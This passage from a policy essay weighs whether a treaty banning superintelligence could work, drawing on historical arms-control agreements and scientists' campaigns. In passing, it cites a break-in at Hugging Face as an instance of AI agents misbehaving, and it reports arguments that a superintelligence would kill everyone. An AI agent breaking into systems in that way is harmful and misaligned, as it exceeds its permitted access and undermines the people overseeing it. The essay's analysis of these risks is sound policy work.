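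The system is now under strain. The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement because of a dispute over Iran, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). Regional disputes had also prevented agreement at the 2015 and 2022 reviews. The Arms Control Association warns in *Out of the Ashes* (2026) that the review process is "becoming irrelevant". Its magazine reported in October that the IAEA had referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

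Nine nuclear-armed countries is still a good result compared with what Kennedy feared, and the treaty is probably part of the reason, along with America's promises to defend its allies. But a ban on superintelligence would have failed completely if nine countries ended up with one. If Soares is right that a single superintelligence would kill everybody, the ban also couldn't exempt the countries that are ahead, as the NPT did.

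### Forbidding a purpose

Germs are harder to ban than plutonium because doctors need them to develop vaccines. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore uses a general purpose criterion, which bans things by their intended purpose instead of listing them. Members may not make or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that this means the ban is not absolute. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax, but hardly anyone could justify keeping a tonne. The wording also covers germs that do not exist yet.

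The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states have joined, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. But it had no means of enforcement. A British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014), *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme.

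That programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) puts its peak workforce at tens of thousands. Some factories were kept ready to make thousands of tonnes of germ agents within a year of being ordered to. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments got firm evidence of the programme only in October 1989, when the director of one institute defected to Britain. American and British officials then raised it with Moscow up to 15 times in just over a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised access to the military laboratories. By 1996 the access talks had collapsed, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote.

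The Soviet case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. If an average of 10,000 people worked on the Soviet programme during the 17 years from 1972 until the director defected, it produced one decisive informant in 170,000 person-years, or a chance of about 0.0006% per person per year. At that rate, a secret project with 300 staff would have a 0.2% chance each year of producing such an informant, compared with 95% if the rate were 1% per person. The rate for AI engineers is probably somewhere between these two. Many of the Soviet workers didn't know what they were part of, and hardly any could travel.

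A lack of inspections also hurts countries that obey. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but for over a year afterwards an American double agent kept telling Moscow that it continued in secret. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, suggests that this disinformation may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg's later paper concludes that it didn't affect the decision to cheat. Either way, the Americans had stopped and had no good way to prove it. The convention still has no independent inspectors, which Prior (2026) complains about in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

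The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, kept the general purpose criterion and added declarations and inspections, which the earlier treaty lacked. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount suited to that purpose. Separate lists determine what companies must declare and where inspectors look. Sarin is on the strictest list, and a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on that list. Inspectors from a dedicated organisation in The Hague watched members destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, over 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

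Both parts of the definition have proved necessary. Chlorine is not on any of the lists because waterworks depend on it, but Syrian forces still broke the convention when they dropped it on towns. Novichok nerve agents weren't listed either when an attacker used one on a former Russian spy in England in 2018. They were still illegal, and members added them to the lists the following year. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July on seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny.

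So the definition worked well even where states didn't comply. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, despite many accusations. That is a bad sign for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which also relies on such inspections.

A general purpose criterion suits weapons better than superintelligence, because the danger of a weapon comes mainly from what its owner means to do. The companies working towards superintelligence mean to cure diseases and make money, and people who want a ban think it would kill everybody whatever the companies intended. A treaty that allowed AI for peaceful purposes would allow all of this work. The drafters could instead forbid any work intended to produce superintelligence, but a company could say that it intended something else. The combination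 of a broad rule with lists that officials can update is more useful, because the rule covers new methods and companies can learn from the lists what they have to report.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also defines what it bans by purpose, but much more narrowly. It forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle cameras, even if somebody loses their sight by accident. The protocol provides for no inspections. Several countries had developed such weapons, but hardly any had deployed them when the ban came, and there has been no confirmed use in battle since. However, armies gave up very little, since they had other ways to disable a soldier.

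### Ranges and lists

Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) had the clearest definition of all. It banned every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Range is an ability, as superhuman intelligence would be, but engineers can measure it. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance over which it had been tested.

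The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah. Khrushchev had refused even one visit in 1963, so a government that rejects inspectors today may later accept them.

But countries can disagree even about how far a missile can fly. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres. Russia later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly because China had never joined and had built many such missiles.

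The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, starting with a list of eight. Each country reports how much it makes, imports and exports, and the permitted amounts fall on a timetable. Members could exempt essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. They also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made it expensive to stay out, and richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to alternatives. Every country in the UN has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals.

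After 2012, air-monitoring stations detected too much CFC-11, a banned gas, and researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within a few years. As with the 1963 test ban, people could detect the violation from another country. AI has no comparable signal, because an illegal training run releases nothing into the air except heat.

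The most useful feature to copy is how members tighten the limits. They try to agree, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts to a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. The United States and China are unlikely to give up the vetoes that Scher and colleagues offer them over the compute limit, but they might accept a timetable that divides the limit by six every year unless both agree to stop. A veto would then keep the limit falling, whereas in the present draft it lets the limit become less effective over time.

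### Two failures

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or run every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license the rest. Earlier that year, an American committee had worked out which activities were dangerous. Its members doubted that inspectors alone could stop national nuclear industries from cheating. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

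The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to give them up once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs outlawed and destroyed first, with controls to follow. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The first Soviet bomb exploded in 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build it before Baruch presented his plan, so perhaps no wording would have saved the plan.

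Of the earlier schemes, this one is closest in ambition to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their draft avoids the dispute over vetoes by giving one to each of the two main powers, with the drawbacks already described. The dispute over who disarms first should be easier to settle this time, as long as nobody has a superintelligence to give up.

The second attempt failed because governments could not agree on which branch to ban, something Tyson assumes people can do. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty against cloning human babies. Almost every government opposed such cloning. But the United States, Costa Rica and many others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, while Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to leave that to each country. Both kinds of cloning start with a scientist putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. They differ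 in whether somebody then places the embryo in a womb.

In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a treaty on human cloning. In 2005 the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls for a ban on human cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", wording that each side could interpret as it liked.

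Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could easily repeat this. Some would forbid only superintelligence, some would include AGI, and Scher and colleagues would restrict a good deal of research. If those who want a broader ban reject a narrower one, they may get neither. Still, there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Many countries banned cloning babies on their own, and few people wanted to do it anyway.

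| Agreement | What it banned | Where the line ran | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National control of dangerous nuclear work | Dangerous or safe activities | International ownership and inspectors | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions, except underground | Where the explosion happens or its debris lands | None in the text; each side watches from afar | Superpowers obeyed, but tested underground |
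| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons for all but five states | Weapons not defined; inspectors count ingredients | IAEA inspectors | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins as weapons | Purpose | No inspectors | Large secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles | Range of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |
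| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | List with falling limits | National reports, air monitoring | About 99% phased out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Toxic chemicals as weapons | Purpose, plus lists | Inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed; some attacks since |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind | Purpose of the design | None | No confirmed use in battle |
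| UN cloning talks, 2001–2005 | Disputed | Never agreed | None | Non-binding declaration |

### What the successes had in common

The most successful of these agreements are probably the Montreal Protocol, the INF Treaty while it lasted, and the test ban within its limits. They share several advantages, but a ban on superintelligence would have only some of them.

Inspectors could count or measure what earlier treaties banned, such as missiles or the tonnes of chemicals a plant produced. Germs are much harder to police this way because a flask of them can grow into a weapon, and AI models are harder still because anybody can copy one in minutes. Inspectors can count chips, though not superintelligence itself. This only partly solves the problem, since the same chips also have legal uses and a fixed number of them can do more every year.

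Governments usually had a substitute for what they banned. Chemical companies could sell other refrigerants, the weapons laboratories could test underground, and both superpowers kept thousands of missiles on submarines and aircraft. AlphaFold and today's chatbots can replace superintelligence for some purposes, such as finding drugs, but not for an investor betting on the automation of all office work or a general who wants a decisive advantage. The comparison with earlier treaties is again partial at best.

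Treaties also fared better when what they banned had little value. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them. AI companies and their investors, by contrast, are making one of the largest bets in history. According to the AMNH transcript, Kate Crawford said that the big technology companies were spending $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. She put the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in today's money, so this is almost 20 times as much. The value people see in superintelligence makes it much harder to ban, unless leaders come to believe that it would kill them.

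People had usually seen the harm. They knew about Hiroshima, the fishermen and the soldiers gassed in the First World War. The ozone case is more encouraging, because governments signed a few weeks before scientists proved what was causing the hole over Antarctica, although the hole itself had already been found. The break-in at Hugging Face shows AI agents misbehaving, but that is far from showing that a superintelligence would kill everyone. I think giving this more than a quarter would be generous.

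The strongest advantage of a superintelligence ban is the small number of producers it would have to police. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from the replacements. Even fewer companies can make the most advanced AI chips, whereas chemical weapons inspectors have thousands of factories to worry about. This advantage could disappear if training needs fewer or less advanced chips.

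### How superintelligence differs from all of them

Negotiators have never had to ban something that nobody had built, that might bring such large benefits, and whose ingredients were already in everyday use. Each of these problems has come up before in a milder form. For example, when governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, nobody had yet put one there, but engineers knew well what such a weapon would be. By contrast, experts still disagree about whether present methods can produce superintelligence.

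Chemical weapons inspectors have long dealt with ingredients that have everyday uses. But a company that gets better at making pesticides doesn't get closer to making sarin (although a German chemist did discover the first nerve agents while looking for insecticides in the 1930s). An AI company that keeps improving its assistant does get closer to the banned product, even if nobody there intends to build it.

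A superintelligence ban may differ from earlier treaties most in how few violations it can tolerate. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the treaty's start until the Soviet collapse, without causing a global catastrophe. If supporters of the ban are right about superintelligence, even one successful violation would be too many. If the chance of a successful violation were 2% each year, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 45% (1 − 0.98^30). Lowering that to 14% would require a yearly chance of 0.5%. Few of the treaties in the table have a record that good. Even so, a ban that eventually failed could buy time for safety research.

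### Tyson's Cold War

Tyson expects a treaty because he thinks mutual assured destruction made the superpowers negotiate. He is partly right, since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 scared both governments and made them keener on a test ban, which they signed ten months later. But Burr and Montford show that both governments were also worried about public anger over fallout, and that Kennedy wanted to stop or isolate China's nuclear programme. The test ban also did not reduce the number of weapons.

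The dates are also a problem for Tyson's argument. People saw what an atomic bomb does in 1945, and both superpowers had one by 1949, but they took another 23 years to agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles, in 1972. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It is now around 12,000, and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending or after it was over. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals ran out in February 2026. Fear of destruction has never produced a ban, and all nine nuclear powers still have their bombs.

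That isn't surprising, because mutual assured destruction keeps each side safe only if both keep the weapons to retaliate. This is an argument for managing an existing danger, and it doesn't directly support a ban made in advance. Soares thinks that if leaders waited to see superintelligence in action, as they had seen the bomb, nobody would be left to negotiate.

A different part of the history supports Tyson better. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that the Soviet Union might cheat on a test ban, but argued that the United States would still be at greater risk without the treaty. A government can make the same comparison about superintelligence without trusting its rivals or having perfect inspections. But it has to believe that the danger is real, and that was much easier to believe about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

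Governments have also banned a few weapons in advance, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit. Both bans have largely held, although the Soviet Union soon deployed a missile designed to fly only part of an orbit, which the wording of the orbital ban didn't clearly cover. Fear of mutual destruction had little to do with the laser ban, and in both cases governments gave up something they could easily do without.

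### Would it be easier than nuclear arms control?

Soares told the museum audience that stopping the race to superintelligence "would be easier than nuclear arms control". He has a good case about what countries would have to give up. No army depends on superintelligence for its defence, and no country would have to dismantle one without knowing whether a rival had secretly kept its own. Nuclear weapons also protect their owners, at least in theory, whereas Soares thinks a superintelligence would kill whoever built it. If governments agreed with him, they would have less reason to cheat than any nuclear power has had.

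Soares is less convincing on the practical side. Nuclear inspectors look for a few rare materials whose dangerous quantities hardly change, while AI inspectors would have to watch ordinary commercial computers, keep lowering the limits and probably monitor research too. Most people might notice little difference, as he promises, but anyone who owned a data centre or worked in machine learning would. An AI treaty would also have to stop the most valuable companies in the world from improving their main product, which nuclear arms control never had to do.

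The comparison also depends on which part of nuclear arms control Soares means. Banning superintelligence would surely be easier than persuading nine countries to give up their nuclear weapons, which nobody has managed, but it looks much harder than the 1963 test ban. The fairest comparison may be with the NPT, which also relies on counting ingredients, and Soares is probably too optimistic about matching it. The NPT let the five leading countries keep their nuclear weapons and has survived four others acquiring them. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leading countries first and restrain the rest more effectively than the NPT has.

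## Have scientists' appeals led to treaties before?

Scientists campaigned for several of those treaties years before governments signed them. Non-scientists always campaigned for them too, and other scientists sometimes opposed them, so judging how much difference the scientists' campaigns made takes some care.

### Strontium in baby teeth

In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and two colleagues wrote a petition calling for "an international agreement to stop the testing of nuclear bombs". In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists who had signed it, and the total later passed 11,000. Pauling argued that fallout would cause cancers and birth defects. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, replied in Life magazine that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Neither man could prove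 his case, because nobody knew what very small doses of radiation do to people.

A group of scientists and other residents of St Louis measured fallout in children's teeth. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves much like calcium in the body. It fell on grass, cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and some of the strontium ended up in their teeth. From December 1958 the group asked parents to send in milk teeth with a card giving the child's date of birth, and it eventually collected about 320,000. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the first results in the journal Science in 1961. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The survey proved that material from the bombs was getting into children, though not that any child had got cancer, and this was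 enough to persuade many parents.

Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, thinks public protest did much to bring about the 1963 test ban. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also gave much of the credit to Pauling and two protest groups. Diplomatic historians tend to put more weight on the Cuban missile crisis and the decision to drop underground tests from the talks. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with "cancer in their bones", so he at least thought the fallout argument would persuade voters.

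Pauling had called for an end to all nuclear tests, but the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests to continue. It did ban atmospheric tests, whose fallout had left radioactive strontium in children's teeth. A campaign based on a measured harm can weaken once that harm declines, even if the larger danger remains.

### Advisers and private meetings

Public petitions were only one route to the test ban. Pauling had thousands of signatures, but a few scientists with access to President Eisenhower changed American policy, first against a ban and then towards one. In June 1957 Teller and two other weapons scientists told Eisenhower that with more tests they could develop "clean" bombs with little fallout, and he became less keen on a ban. The next spring a new committee of science advisers told him that a ban would favour the United States, which was ahead. He then proposed the expert talks on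 detecting tests.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 was much more ambitious than Pauling's petition. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote it, Albert Einstein signed it a week before he died, and nine other eminent scientists signed too. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It asked governments to settle all their disputes peacefully, which none could have publicly refused to do or actually done.

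The manifesto's lasting result was a series of private meetings. The first took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met without representing their governments. At a later meeting, American and Soviet scientists devised a way to monitor underground tests with sealed, automatic earthquake detectors instead of foreign inspectors. Khrushchev offered to accept three of the detectors in December 1962. His offer wasn't enough to save a complete test ban, but the scientists' idea had reached the top of the Soviet government within months. From 1964, Americans at the Pugwash meetings also argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. Soviet officials at first found this absurd, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts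 substantial credit, but notes that they worked only when Soviet leaders were willing to listen.

Western and Chinese AI scientists have held somewhat similar meetings since 2023. Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao are among the conveners. If Pugwash is a guide, these meetings may be most useful for solving specific verification problems, which gets much less attention than a letter signed by celebrities.

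The biologist Matthew Meselson is probably the best example of what one scientist with access to officials can do. He spent the summer of 1963 at the US arms control agency, where he asked an officer why the army wanted germ weapons. The officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson saw this as a reason to get rid of them, because a rich country with nuclear weapons gains nothing by showing poorer countries how to kill people cheaply. In 1967 he and others gave President Johnson a petition from about 5,000 scientists, mostly about the use of chemicals in Vietnam, but Johnson did little. Two years later Henry Kissinger, who knew Meselson from Harvard and was now running Nixon's National Security Council, asked him for advice. Nixon gave up germ weapons in November 1969.

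Nixon had other reasons. Thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah the year before, Congress was asking questions, and the defence secretary wanted a review. Many officers doubted that germ weapons were much use in battle. Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that if anyone used germs on America, "we'll nuke 'em". Jonathan Tucker, who wrote a detailed history of the decision, treats Meselson as one influence among several. Nixon's reasoning is hard to apply to superintelligence, because he had a stronger weapon in reserve and could give up germ weapons without losing much.

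### Thirteen years for ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in Nature about CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it is freed to react again each time. Three months later Molina and Rowland called for a ban on releasing CFCs.

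Molina and Rowland had calculated a loss of ozone that nobody had yet observed, which makes this case closer to superintelligence than fallout is. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 on the basis of the theory. Estimates of the eventual loss then fluctuated, as did public interest. America's National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 16% in 1979 but only 2–4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, which no model had predicted. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

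Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, credits scientists with a critical part in the talks. American business also helped. DuPont and its competitors already faced restrictions at home and preferred rules that also applied to foreign companies. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone was enough for a partial ban in the United States, but the treaty came only after scientists had measured ozone loss and companies wanted an agreement. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have a theory and some early incidents, but AI companies mostly want something milder.

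### When scientists stop their own work

Scientists can also halt their own research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and about putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria that can live in people. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that required better containment for riskier experiments. The American government turned these into formal guidelines the next year.

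This is the most successful moratorium scientists have organised, and it involved no treaty. It helped that the pause was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those depended on public money that officials could take away. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that most of the researchers had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many later worked for companies. The leading AI laboratories belong to companies, which ignored scientists' 2023 call for a six-month pause.

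The danger that worried Berg never appeared, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. But the halt delayed research by only a few months, and by 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made with the new technique. A ban on superintelligence would do far more harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, and a strict one would also prevent the experiments that might show it wasn't needed.

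Mirror life is a closer parallel. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

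Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and giving up that long-held goal made their warning more convincing than one from outsiders. They also lost relatively little by stopping, because mirror molecules, which may make good drugs, can be produced without a living mirror bacterium. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed at what stage research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would help to produce drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. This is the problem of precursors again, though far fewer people want this one. Nobody is known to be building a mirror bacterium, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted in January 2026 that governments still had no plan for the danger.

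Scientists sometimes oppose a technology before it exists, as they have with mirror life. AI researchers could do the same, but they would have to persuade their employers as well as one another.

### The letter against killer robots

AI researchers have sought a treaty before. In July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An autonomous weapon picks its target and attacks without a person approving each strike. The physicist Stephen Hawking signed, as did Musk, Wozniak, Hinton, Russell and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers. LeCun also signed, though he now disagrees with some of the other signatories about superintelligence.

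The signers argued that these weapons were years rather than decades away and needed no rare materials. They warned that if one large military power pressed ahead, others would follow, and that cheap autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", sold on the black market to terrorists and dictators. The signers compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons because they didn't want their science used for killing.

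The diplomacy began before the letter. A coalition of campaign groups called Stop Killer Robots formed in 2013, and governments held their first talks in Geneva in 2014. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which members add separate protocols on particular weapons, including the one on blinding lasers. The letter brought the subject far more publicity than diplomats could have. In 2017 the talks moved to a formal group of government experts, which has been discussing the problem ever since.

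A scientist's signature is a poor guide to what the scientist's company will do years later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed in 2015. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

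### Meaningful human control

Much of the argument in Geneva has been about the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It caught on because nearly everybody could support it. The Pentagon's rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more to the commander's discretion.

Suppose an officer marks out a square kilometre on a map and sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds there in the next two hours, leaving the drone to select the individual targets. A supporter of the American wording could say that the officer has exercised judgement by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. A critic would want to know whether anyone could call the drone off if a school bus drove into the square, and how reliably the drone can tell a bus from a tank. Hardly anyone would call it control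 if the officer had marked out a whole country and given the drone a month, but there is no obvious area or length of time that separates the two cases.

Having a human approve every strike doesn't fully solve this either, because a tired operator with a few seconds per target may approve everything. The approvals in ControlAI's bill could fail in a similar way.

Some countries have used the definition to support a ban that would not constrain them. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but one of the features it listed was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started. Few militaries would want such a weapon. Volker Türk's proposal is more useful. He would forbid autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*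 (Edwards, 2026). The second part of his proposal closely resembles Soares's objection to modern AI.

### From New York to Geneva

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so supporters of a treaty did much better there, although its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. It passed the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour, but two years later it voted against a similar text. The latest resolution had the support of 163 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

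António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked governments to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. On 4 September, the last day of the expert group's session, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The group did agree on a set of elements for a possible treaty. Supporters held a forum in New York on 23 September to demand that negotiations begin in November. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), the forum was sponsored by six governments, the Red Cross and the institute, and more than 70 countries had already said they were ready to negotiate. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, added that countries need to know that restraint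 won't harm their legitimate security interests.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of which is a major military power, turned the demand into a formal proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their proposal for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. They left the prohibitions for the negotiators to settle.

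The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Guterres urged delegates to work towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but negotiations over the rest of the week weakened it. The table shows how the wording changed, based on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). His newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that supports a treaty and whose founder, Beatrice Fihn, also signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

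| When | What the delegates would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions, that might not be binding |
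| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considers the existing laws of war sufficient and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

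ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while Fihn said it put off the problem for two more years. Fihn seems closer to the truth. The experts now have a mandate to draft a document, which they lacked before, but Russia or the United States can reject it in 2028 in the same way.

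They can do this because the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can stop a decision. If each member had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accepted would be 28% (0.99^128). The actual odds were worse, since Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen opponents, including Israel. Members last tightened the rules on a kind of weapon in 1996, when they did so for landmines.

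Even those landmine rules disappointed many governments, which went outside the CCW and agreed a full ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but far fewer countries made or sold mines afterwards. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will have to leave the CCW too. That might work fairly well for weapons, because a treaty among 100 countries would shrink the market and embarrass the armies that still used them. Such a treaty would do much less to prevent superintelligence, because almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China, and it takes only one developer to build it.

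### What the successful appeals had

Four advantages recur in these cases: a measured harm, a demand specific enough to carry out, access to the people in charge, and a great power that wanted the result.

| Appeal | Measured harm | Specific demand | Access | Willing great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling and the baby teeth | Yes | Yes | Through presidential advisers | Both, by 1963 |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto | Only from smaller bombs | No | Later, through Pugwash | No |
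| Meselson on germ weapons | Hardly | Yes | Very good | United States |
| Molina and Rowland | Not until 1985 | Yes | Good | United States |
| 2015 letter on autonomous weapons | Some, and disputed | Partly | Some | No |
| Superintelligence | Not from superintelligence itself | Partly | Some | Not so far |

Scientists' appeals are more likely to succeed when the harm has been measured, but Nixon and the American officials who banned CFC spray cans acted with little measured harm to go on. This is encouraging for people who want to ban superintelligence, because they can't wait until its harm has been measured. The break-in at Hugging Face may partly serve as evidence of harm. It helped prompt the employees' letter in July, though that letter asked only for the ability to slow down.

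The demand that "no one should build" superintelligence has a clear aim, but it is less specific than Pauling's demand to end nuclear tests. Everybody knew what a nuclear test was, whereas even the people drafting bans define superintelligence differently. "Meaningful human control," the phrase used in the debate over autonomous weapons, is similarly vague. Such terms attract signatures, but diplomats can then spend a decade arguing over what they mean.

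The scientists have mixed access to governments. Some advise them, and in September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, as Aguirre notes. But those two want common standards and cooperation, not a ban. The people best placed to persuade governments, as Meselson did, run the companies that a ban would stop. In the week of the briefing, Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

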